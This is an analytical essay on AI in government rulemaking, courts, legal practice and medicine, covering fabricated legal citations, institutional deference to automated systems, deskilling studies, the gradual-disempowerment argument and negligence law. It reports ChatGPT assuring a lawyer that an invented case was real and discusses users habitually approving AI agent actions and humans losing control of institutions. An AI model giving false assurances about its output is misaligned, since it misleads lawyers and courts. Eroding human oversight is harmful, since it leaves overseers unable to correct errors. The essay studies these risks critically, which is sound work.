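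The department will also delete prompts and outputs after seven days unless they count as official records and staff transfer them to its records system. A reviewer who opens the draft after that may be unable to see what the official asked for, which Ascher wants reviewers to know. It may also be harder to find out later whether anybody did the reasoning. ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, and that it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since the president's return, including more than 100 attorneys.

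The US housing department and the consumer finance bureau also use an AI tool called SweetREX, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. The group warns that agencies often buy such systems from contractors under procurement rules that require little transparency, while the law on rulemaking requires much more. Public Citizen, which opposes the tool, says SweetREX could pick out regulations to eliminate and draft both the proposal and the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. Its description is based on a version still in development in August 2025, so the finished tool may differ.

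Agencies more commonly use AI to sort public comments. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now analyses comments with a generative AI tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Summarising comments, like drafting any text, involves choosing what to include. If a summary leaves out an objection that only one engineer raised, the official who reads it won't know about the objection, but a court may still expect the agency to have answered it.

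Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, told the panel covered by Government Executive that courts look for a rational connection between an agency's evidence, its reasoning and its decision. She thinks this connection could be hard to establish when nobody knows how an AI system reached its result. For drafting, she seems only partly right. A court can read the agency's published explanation even if an AI wrote it, and an official who understands and accepts the reasoning can defend it. The agency has a much bigger problem if its officials first learn the reasons for their decision from the draft.

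### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a broader plan to use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, and it set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that the ruler of Dubai promised a "faster and more precise" process. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports that the plan aims to make lawmaking up to 70% faster and includes a map linking federal and local laws, court rulings and government procedures.

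The next major step was a January 2026 white paper, which the cabinet's secretariat wrote with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The plan is now for AI to produce drafts within limits that people set, and for people to review them. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* notes that one of the white paper's principles puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", which is a sensible change of emphasis from the 70% target. But the white paper describes a vision and is not evidence that an AI-drafted law has worked well.

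In UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the cabinet's secretary-general says authority must remain "firmly human". She also said the country had changed 90% of its laws in four years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026). If drafting becomes much faster, the people who hold that authority will have more to read, and whether they keep it in practice will depend on how many drafts each must approve.

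The system is also meant to search existing law for gaps and conflicts, which seems a more promising use than drafting. If it reports that two laws set different deadlines for the same appeal, an official can check both laws and will lose only a few minutes if the report is wrong. A correct report may expose a problem that nobody had noticed.

### Two court orders withdrawn

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, took back a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The original order named people who weren't parties to the case.

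Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. An intern in Neals' chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals then adopted a written policy on AI. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review drafts and staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cite. The federal courts' administrative office had meanwhile issued interim guidance that cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

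Printing the cited cases is a good remedy for invented ones, but it would do little about a draft that cites real cases and gives too much weight to one side's hardship. Lawyers caught the errors in these orders because they could compare them with the record. Wingate's replacement order still paused the law. He might well have reached that result without AI, but we can't tell from the second order, because he wrote it after the first.

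### Invented citations

The best-known early case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. They had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges looking harder.

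The errors fall into roughly three kinds. Some cited cases don't exist, which anyone with a legal database can discover in a minute. Some quotations don't appear in the real case they are attributed to, so the reader has to open the case and search for them. Some real cases don't support the claim they are cited for, and these errors are the hardest to find because somebody has to read and understand the decision.

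Specialised legal products reduce the first kind of error more reliably than the third. Magesh and colleagues tested several of them in *Hallucination-Free?* and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The tests date from 2024 and current products are probably better, but a link to a real case still doesn't prove that the sentence citing it is right.

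Opposing lawyers don't always catch these errors either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. It refused to award the other side its legal fees for dealing with the brief, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications.

### Does checking cost more than drafting saves?

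Experiments with law students suggest that AI saves a lot of time. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 students do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools raised productivity, measured as quality per minute, by more than a third on most tasks and more than doubled it on some. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analyses but included more invented material. Those who used Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources before it answers, included about as much invented material as students without AI.

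Both systems are now well out of date. The experiment also timed the students but not the review a supervising lawyer would need to do before signing the result, and whether a firm saves anything depends on how long that review takes.

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a memorandum by hand. With AI, the draft takes half an hour, checking its 30 citations at six minutes each takes three hours, and rereading and repairing the argument takes two more. The total is five and a half hours, which saves the lawyer four and a half. If each citation took 15 minutes to check, the lawyer would save no time.

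Checking only a few citations saves time but will probably miss an invented one. If a document has 30 citations, and each has an independent 1% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If exactly one is invented, a lawyer who checks five at random has a one in six chance of catching it.

Omissions are harder to catch. Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a language model where checking its output takes about as much effort as doing the work. In his example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one named case, but would have to redo the research to be sure that it fits all relevant precedent. Similarly, no citation check would reveal that the benefit clause has no provision for late appeals.

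Testing the tool in advance can reduce this problem. Ascher suggests running a language model on the comments from old rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis. This gives a good estimate of how often the model misses an important comment, as long as the new comments resemble the old ones. The test works less well for choices such as the burden of proof, because the old files contain no correct answer to compare with.

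### When refusing to use AI falls short

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association wrote that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently. For now, it said only that they should know enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice about using them. The opinion isn't binding, since each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

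The ABA also expects lawyers to verify AI output, but how much depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract in the full set. This resembles Ascher's test on old comments, and it is hard to reconcile with a blanket rule that a person must check everything. But earlier testing would be a poor excuse for leaving a citation in a brief unchecked, because one invented case can mislead a court.

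Fees put more immediate pressure on lawyers who refuse. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time spent, including time spent checking the draft. The ABA adds that charging the same flat fee for work that AI has made much faster may be unreasonable. In Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, by contrast, the Virginia State Bar holds that spending less time doesn't by itself require a lower fee. Neither opinion forbids a lawyer to work slowly by hand.

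In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), an Ontario judge reduced the legal costs that the losing side had to pay and remarked that AI would have significantly shortened the lawyers' preparation. The remark was about how much the opponent should pay, not whether the lawyers were competent. US courts have punished many lawyers for filing AI-generated text without checking it, but don't seem to have punished any for drafting without AI.

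That seems right for now, at least where AI would write the first draft. A lawyer who refuses may have good reasons, such as a client who doesn't want confidential facts in the system, or an argument so unusual that checking the draft would take longer than writing one. If the client pays by the hour and a tested tool would save nearly half the time, even including the time spent checking, the lawyer should at least tell the client and let them choose.

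Refusing to use AI is harder to defend when its role is to check a text that a person has already written. A lawyer could ask a tool which citations it can't find, or which opposing cases the brief doesn't mention, and then look up each answer. An agency could have its staff analyse the comments first and then ask a model for significant objections they missed. In both cases, people have already made the choices they would have left to AI if it had written the draft, and they lose only the time it takes to check a false alarm. If staff can properly read only 10,000 of 40,000 comments, refusing this search makes it less likely that anyone will consider what the other 30,000 people wrote.

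## How institutions come to defer

An agency that receives more comments than its staff can read may already depend on software. Institutions can become dependent this way gradually, without anyone deciding that the software should be in charge.

Wagner's distinction in Colorado Lawyer between assistance and substitution helps to explain how this happens. A system has become a substitute once its output effectively settles the result, even if somebody still signs. Wagner thinks institutions rarely write this change into a policy. It usually comes from workload, performance targets and practices that make departing from the output slow, costly or bad for a career. Spelled out, the process might look like this:

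1. The institution introduces the system as advice.
2. The system proves right more often than the staff.
3. Staff have to justify departing from it, but not agreeing with it.
4. Managers set staffing and targets to the system's pace.
5. Blame falls on people who depart from it and turn out to be wrong.
6. Staff lose the ability to do the work unaided, and the institution loses spare capacity.
7. Refusing the system now means delay or failure.

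Nobody seems to have followed a single institution through all seven steps. The evidence comes from different institutions at different points, and some of them skipped steps.

### Advice with a good record

The first step, presenting the system as advisory, is easy to document. Insurers called Colossus advisory, and UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a guide. Institutions skip this step when they openly give a system the decision, as clinics do with the retinal software that works without a specialist. That may be safer, because somebody then has to test the system for the job it will actually do.

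Whether the second step occurs depends on the kind of work. The bail algorithm did better than most judges who overrode it, but the second readers in Stockholm found more bleeds than the best detector. An institution can check by having its staff and the system work separately on the same recent cases. If the staff do as well as the system, the second step does not occur.

A good record may also lead people to check less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, which can edit files and run commands but by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

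Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as continued supervision, with users watching the agent and stepping in rather than approving each action. That may be right, but people also have more opportunity to interrupt an agent that doesn't stop for approval. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with catching dangerous mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the product, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

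*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. Their approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. They also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last.

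Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. The comments are weaker evidence of habit than they seem, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The researchers did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust.

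Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that paid testers caught fewer dangerous ones as a session went on. The company made an automated check the default on several plans. The decline among testers is better evidence of habit than the 97% approval rate, since most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself.

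### The price of a written reason

In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides of the child-welfare score. There is a good argument for such rules, since having to give a reason might have stopped some of the bail judges' weaker overrides. But the time it takes to justify an override can also prevent good ones.

Suppose an insurance adjuster has 480 minutes a day to review 100 claims flagged by an AI, and the insurer will deny each one unless the adjuster objects. Accepting a denial takes three minutes, and objecting takes 20. Accepting all 100 would take 300 minutes, leaving 180. Each objection takes 17 minutes longer than an acceptance, so the adjuster has time for only ten. If 15 flags are wrong, the insurer will wrongly deny at least five claims, even if the adjuster spots every mistake.

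Suppose a manager then notices that most claims take only three minutes and raises the load to 120. The adjuster now has time for seven overrides, but 18 flags are wrong, so at least 11 claimants lose out. The override rate has fallen from 10% to about 6%, which the manager could easily mistake for growing confidence in the system.

The insurer could test whether the paperwork matters by waiving it for a randomly chosen half of its adjusters. If they override recommendations no more often than the rest, something else is keeping the override rate down. The insurer could also ask for written reasons for a random sample of agreements. If agreeing and overriding take the same effort, the third step is absent.

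### Robodebt and the missing officers

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks from debt collection so that an agency could handle far more cases. Its central calculation was little more than dividing a person's annual income by 26, so it wasn't modern AI.

Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits, compared the income people reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, an officer used to investigate and could ask an employer for payslips. From 2016, Centrelink used an automated system to ask people to explain the mismatch. If they didn't supply their fortnightly records, the system generally spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

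Suppose somebody earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$13,000, which averages A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. This average makes it look as if the person hid A$500 in every fortnight on benefits.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that officers had handled about 20,000 of these cases a year by hand, and that the department expected about 783,000 in 2016–17. At the old rate, checking them all would have taken 39 years. There were far too few staff for the number of cases, though they hadn't become worse at checking.

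Correcting individual cases did little to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected several debts in 2017 because a person's average income didn't prove what they had earned in a given fortnight. The department running the scheme didn't appeal, but it kept using the method. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began.

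Robodebt skipped the first two steps. Nobody had shown that averaging was more accurate than an officer, and the department didn't introduce it as advice. The government adopted it to save money. Performance targets can also make staff follow a system without any job cuts, as the reported 1% target for nH Predict would have done. The fourth step doesn't happen if an institution has enough staff to investigate disputed cases as fast as the system produces them.

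### Horizon and the presumption that the computer was right

Staff have some reason to expect blame if they go against a system's recommendation and turn out to be wrong. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. In Britain's Post Office scandal, the law also made the computer harder to challenge.

Horizon, which wasn't AI either, was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches from around 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually expected the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch as a contractor, to make it up. The software had no option for disputing the figure, so a sub-postmaster who thought it was wrong had to phone a helpline.

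The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence.

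Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in bulk in 2024.

The presumption can mislead a court, even though most computers work properly most of the time, because a court mainly sees cases in which a person and a computer disagree. Suppose that in a network of 10,000 branches, the software creates a false shortfall in 20 and the sub-postmaster steals money in another 20. The software is right about 99.8% of the branches, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false.

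Horizon produced accounts rather than recommendations, so it is an imperfect comparison for a detector or a risk score. It is still good evidence of what can happen when an institution treats disagreement with a computer as a sign of guilt. An institution can check its disciplinary records for the fifth step, which is absent if people who followed a wrong recommendation face the same consequences as people who departed from a correct one.

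### Does unaided skill decline?

Many people worry that doctors who work with AI will lose their skills, but there is little direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that had measured this in clinical practice.

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

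Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5), and an association remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), thinks the heavier workload might explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. If they were hurrying, they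 would probably have found less.

Lost skill alone also doesn't easily explain the results of the examinations with AI. Endoscopists using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped and only the unaided examinations had suffered, we would expect a figure above 28.4%. Haste, a different mix of patients, or a loss of attention large enough to outweigh the AI's help would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in them had already become worse.

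In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away altogether. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
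| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning during those months, and some did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest loss of skill could have gone unnoticed.

Both studies could be right. Endoscopists may look less carefully while they regularly use AI and recover once they stop, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The studies also used different measures. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed in Poland, so the drop may have been mostly in small growths that the Norwegian measure leaves out.

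AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, although the study included only six endoscopists.

A hospital that switches off its AI can probably recover from a lapse in attention much faster than from a loss of skill. To tell the two apart, it could schedule regular days without AI and track its doctors' detection rate on those days over several years. If the rate holds steady, the sixth step has not occurred as far as skill is concerned.

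### When refusal means delay

Doctors who keep all their skill can still depend on an AI system because there are too few of them to do the work without it. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. A screening programme that sees 1,000 women a week and has every mammogram read twice needs 2,000 readings a week. If it used AI and reduced its radiologists' hours by 44%, they could supply only about 1,120. If the radiologists then lost confidence in the AI and went back to reading every mammogram twice, they could screen only 560 women a week, and the backlog would grow by 440 women each week.

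Before the cuts, the programme could have gone back to working without the AI and lost little more than money. A radiologist who refuses to use it after the cuts makes women wait for a mammogram, even though a manager removed the alternative.

An institution can test for the seventh step by running the service without the system on a planned day. If it gets through the day with some overtime, refusal is still possible. A written plan for outages is much weaker evidence, because the people named in it may have left or forgotten how to do the work.

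### The argument from competition

A hospital could stop at any of the seven steps, for example by keeping its second readers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that competition will make stopping expensive, and that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI deceives or attacks anyone.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence an institution by striking, leaving or withholding their cooperation, as well as by voting. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and these forms of pressure weaken.

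A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster and more cheaply will lose business to one that hands them to AI. Its managers may see the danger in handing them over and still do it, because otherwise the firm would shrink or close. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Firms that have grown rich through AI can also lobby for rules that favour more of it, while the workers who might have objected have less bargaining power.

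Even if each institution is right that the AI decides better in the cases it faces, people could still end up with little say over what institutions do. This is the strongest version of the worry about deference, because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

The argument is strongest where customers can switch easily and mistakes are hard to see. An insurer that pays adjusters to examine every flag may have to charge higher premiums, and few customers will know how it handles claims until they make one. The argument is weaker for a benefits agency or a court, which has no direct competitor. Robodebt shows that a public agency can remove human checks even without a competitor, but the pressure there came from a budget, which a government can decide to increase. The argument also assumes that AI will become better or cheaper at nearly everything people contribute, including supervision.

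### The reply that institutions adopt slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread gradually, especially where mistakes are dangerous, leaving time to notice problems and write rules. They distinguish between what AI can do and how quickly organisations change to use it. They compare its likely pace to that of electricity, which factories took decades to benefit from fully because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it.

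Narayanan and Kapoor also think control involves much more than a person approving each output. Engineers can limit what a system may do, monitor it, audit its results and build in automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, and argue that firms have a commercial reason to do it well, since a system that makes expensive mistakes is a bad investment.

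Slow adoption is less reassuring than it seems, because an institution that takes 20 years to reach the seventh step still reaches it if nobody turns back. Adoption can also be fast. Centrelink went from thousands of cases a year to plans for hundreds of thousands very quickly, perhaps because the people harmed by its mistakes had little power. Courts and public inquiries eventually exposed both Robodebt and Horizon, but only after Robodebt had run for more than three years and sub-postmasters had waited about two decades.

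The point about other forms of control is more convincing. A hospital that audits a random sample of mammograms doesn't need a radiologist to stay alert through every one, but somebody still has to be able to tell whether the audited readings were right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI wears down the skills that supervision requires. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. This is a position paper, and the colonoscopy studies give it mixed support. It also says institutions can counteract the problem, for instance by rotating staff and giving them practice, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the title suggests.

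Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to whether institutions can keep enough skilled people at a price they are willing to pay. Several trends would help to settle it:

| What to follow over several years | Favours Kulveit and colleagues | Favours Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that keep people in charge of decisions | They lose customers or funding to those that don't | They hold their position, perhaps because they make fewer costly mistakes |
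| Errors planted in reviewers' ordinary work | Reviewers catch fewer as they gain experience with a system | Reviewers or auditors catch as many as before |
| Planned days without the system | Delays get longer each year, or managers cancel the exercise | The service copes about as well each year |
| What happens after a serious failure | The institution keeps using the system because it can't work without it | The institution limits or withdraws the system and carries on |

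We would learn much less from the number of organisations using AI. Kulveit and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor all expect that number to rise, and it doesn't distinguish a hospital that could stop using AI tomorrow from one that couldn't.

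## When overriding or ignoring a system counts as negligence

Staff often follow a system because they expect blame if they depart from it and turn out to be wrong. The law justifies only part of that fear. To win a claim against the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag and missed a bleed, the patient would have to prove four things:

1. The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care. Doctors rarely dispute this about their own patients.
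2. The radiologist breached that duty by falling below the standard of care.
3. The breach caused the injury, so reasonable care would probably have prevented it.
4. The patient suffered harm that the law compensates, such as brain damage.

A negligence claim can fail on causation even when the carelessness is plain, though most arguments about AI concern the breach. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor failed to refer a man whose lump was cancerous, and the delay cut the man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The man lost his claim because he would probably have died within ten years even with a prompt referral. Some US states would have compensated him for the lost chance. In England, a patient whose bleed would probably have caused the same damage without the clot-dissolving drug could also lose, however careless the radiologist was.

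### Custom and reasonable care

Courts can set the standard of care by what people in a trade or profession usually do, or by what they reasonably should do. In March 1928 two tugs without working radio receivers lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey, while other tugs had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Hardly any operators supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held that this was no defence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

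Medicine has traditionally been an exception, since judges and jurors can't easily tell good practice from bad. In England, under the *Bolam* case of 1957, professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that under *Bolitho*, decided 40 years later, the body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Many US courts have also relied on medical custom. In a rare departure, the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

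US law may be moving towards a standard of reasonable care. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a restatement on medical malpractice. It defines the standard of care as what similar providers would regard as competent, so a jury can find that a common practice isn't good enough. The restatement binds only courts that have adopted it.

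The difference between a custom standard and a reasonable-care standard matters most while a system is new. Suppose a fifth of hospitals use a very good bleed detector. A pure custom standard protects the other hospitals from liability because they are doing what most hospitals do, but under a reasonable-care standard, a court can ask why they didn't buy the detector.

### The Hand formula

Hand later proposed a test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the loss, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *PL*).

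Suppose it costs $300 to have a second radiologist recheck a flagged scan, and a missed bleed causes a $50,000 loss. The recheck is warranted if more than 0.6% of flags are correct, because the expected loss from skipping it then exceeds $300. That expected loss is $2,000 per flag if 4% of flags are correct, but only $100 if 0.2% are.

These figures assume that the recheck always prevents the loss. If it catches 80% of the missed bleeds, and treatment can still prevent the damage in half of those, then a flag with a 4% chance of being true gives a 1.6% chance of preventing the loss. The recheck is then worth $800, which is more than the $300 burden, so it's still due. If the flag had only a 1% chance of being true, the recheck would be worth $200. The burden can also exceed $300, because a patient whose stroke comes from a clot loses brain tissue while waiting for the second radiologist.

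The probability should be the chance that a flag is true when the radiologist has looked at the scan and disagrees. In Stockholm, the lowest estimate of that chance was 13%, for disagreements with the board-certified readers. Even at 13%, a recheck is worth $6,500 under the simple version of the formula. By this reasoning, the radiologist in the jury story should have asked someone else to look. But the formula supports only a duty to recheck. If a colleague also finds nothing, overriding the flag may be reasonable.

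Courts rarely do this arithmetic, partly because there is no agreed dollar value for brain damage, but it still shows how hindsight misleads. If a hospital gets 1,000 flags and 0.2% are true, rechecking all of them costs $300,000 and prevents at most two losses, worth $100,000. If the hospital rechecks none, two patients are harmed, and a jury that hears about one of them will find it hard to believe that $300 was too much to spend on a recheck.

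### Failing to buy, consult, override or follow correctly

An accusation that somebody "misused AI" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Likely defendant | Main question about breach |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital never bought the system | Hospital | Would a reasonable hospital have bought it at that price? |
| The doctor had the system but didn't consult it | Doctor and employer | Would a competent doctor in that post have consulted it? |
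| The doctor overrode a correct recommendation | Doctor and employer | Was the override reasonable on what the doctor knew? |
| The doctor followed a wrong recommendation | Doctor, employer and perhaps the developer | Should the doctor have noticed the error? |

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) covers all of these in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. The taskforce is a group of legal experts chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, and it published the final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but the UKJT says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on other technologies.

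The UKJT's example of failing to buy a system is a radiologist who doesn't use one that is extremely effective at identifying tumours and was available "at a reasonable cost", according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*. The example is close to *The T.J. Hooper* and includes both the burden of buying the system and the benefit of using it. It assumes the system is effective, but a claimant would need evidence that the particular product works well on patients like those at the hospital, because approved detectors in Stockholm varied widely in how many bleeds they found. An employed radiologist also seldom controls the budget, so the hospital seems the more natural defendant.

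Failing to consult a system is easier to prove, because the hospital has already paid for it. Under the statement, a court would ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. A radiologist who switches off a detector that runs automatically would need a better excuse than an emergency physician who doesn't stop to question a chatbot. The UKJT also gives the example of an auditor facing so many similar transactions that people couldn't possibly review them all. (Its example for solicitors concerns advising a client on AI-assisted document review, which belongs with lawyers' competence rules.)

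Without an output on file, both of these claims raise a problem of causation, because it is unclear what the system would have recommended. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that the UKJT expects experts to fill some gaps by experiment. For example, they could run the old version of a detector on the original scan. A language model may answer differently each time, but if it names the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 runs, it would probably have named it for the doctor. Courts may also judge a patient's evidence generously if a professional or developer should have kept records and didn't.

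A doctor who never opened the system might reply that they would have overridden it anyway. The doctor in *Bolitho* made a similar argument. She hadn't attended a sick child and said she wouldn't have intubated him if she had. The court asked whether that choice would itself have been negligent. By the same reasoning, the doctor who ignored the system escapes liability only if overriding it would have been defensible.

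When someone overrides a system, the recommendation is on file, often with a time and sometimes with a reason. This makes causation easier to prove, but the claimant still has to show that the override was unreasonable at the time. Under *Bolam*, clearing a flagged scan isn't negligent if responsible radiologists looking at the same images and the same flag would also have cleared it, and their view withstands logical analysis. A written reason can therefore help the doctor's defence as well as the claimant's case. A note such as "Flag corresponds to a calcification, also visible on last year's scan" protects the doctor much better than a click on "dismiss".

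According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, a poor understanding of the tool or a failure to oversee its output would point to negligence. The law firm advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Staff who now justify only their overrides would then also have to justify their agreement, but keeping these records would use up much of the time that AI saves.

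If relying on the tool was reasonable, however, the claim against the doctor fails even though a mistake harmed the patient. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) expected this to happen regularly. Negligence law holds people responsible only for harm they could have avoided by taking more care, and many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't see, so a user can't tell the tool's errors from its successes. Selbst feared that using the technology would make injuries statistically certain, with nobody at fault.

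His argument is weaker for a bleed detector than for a program that predicts a dangerous infection six hours before any symptoms. A radiologist can look for the bleed on the scan, but a nurse has nothing to check the prediction against. The hospital can still measure how often the prediction program is wrong, so it could be negligent for buying a bad one or for failing to notice that a good one had got worse.

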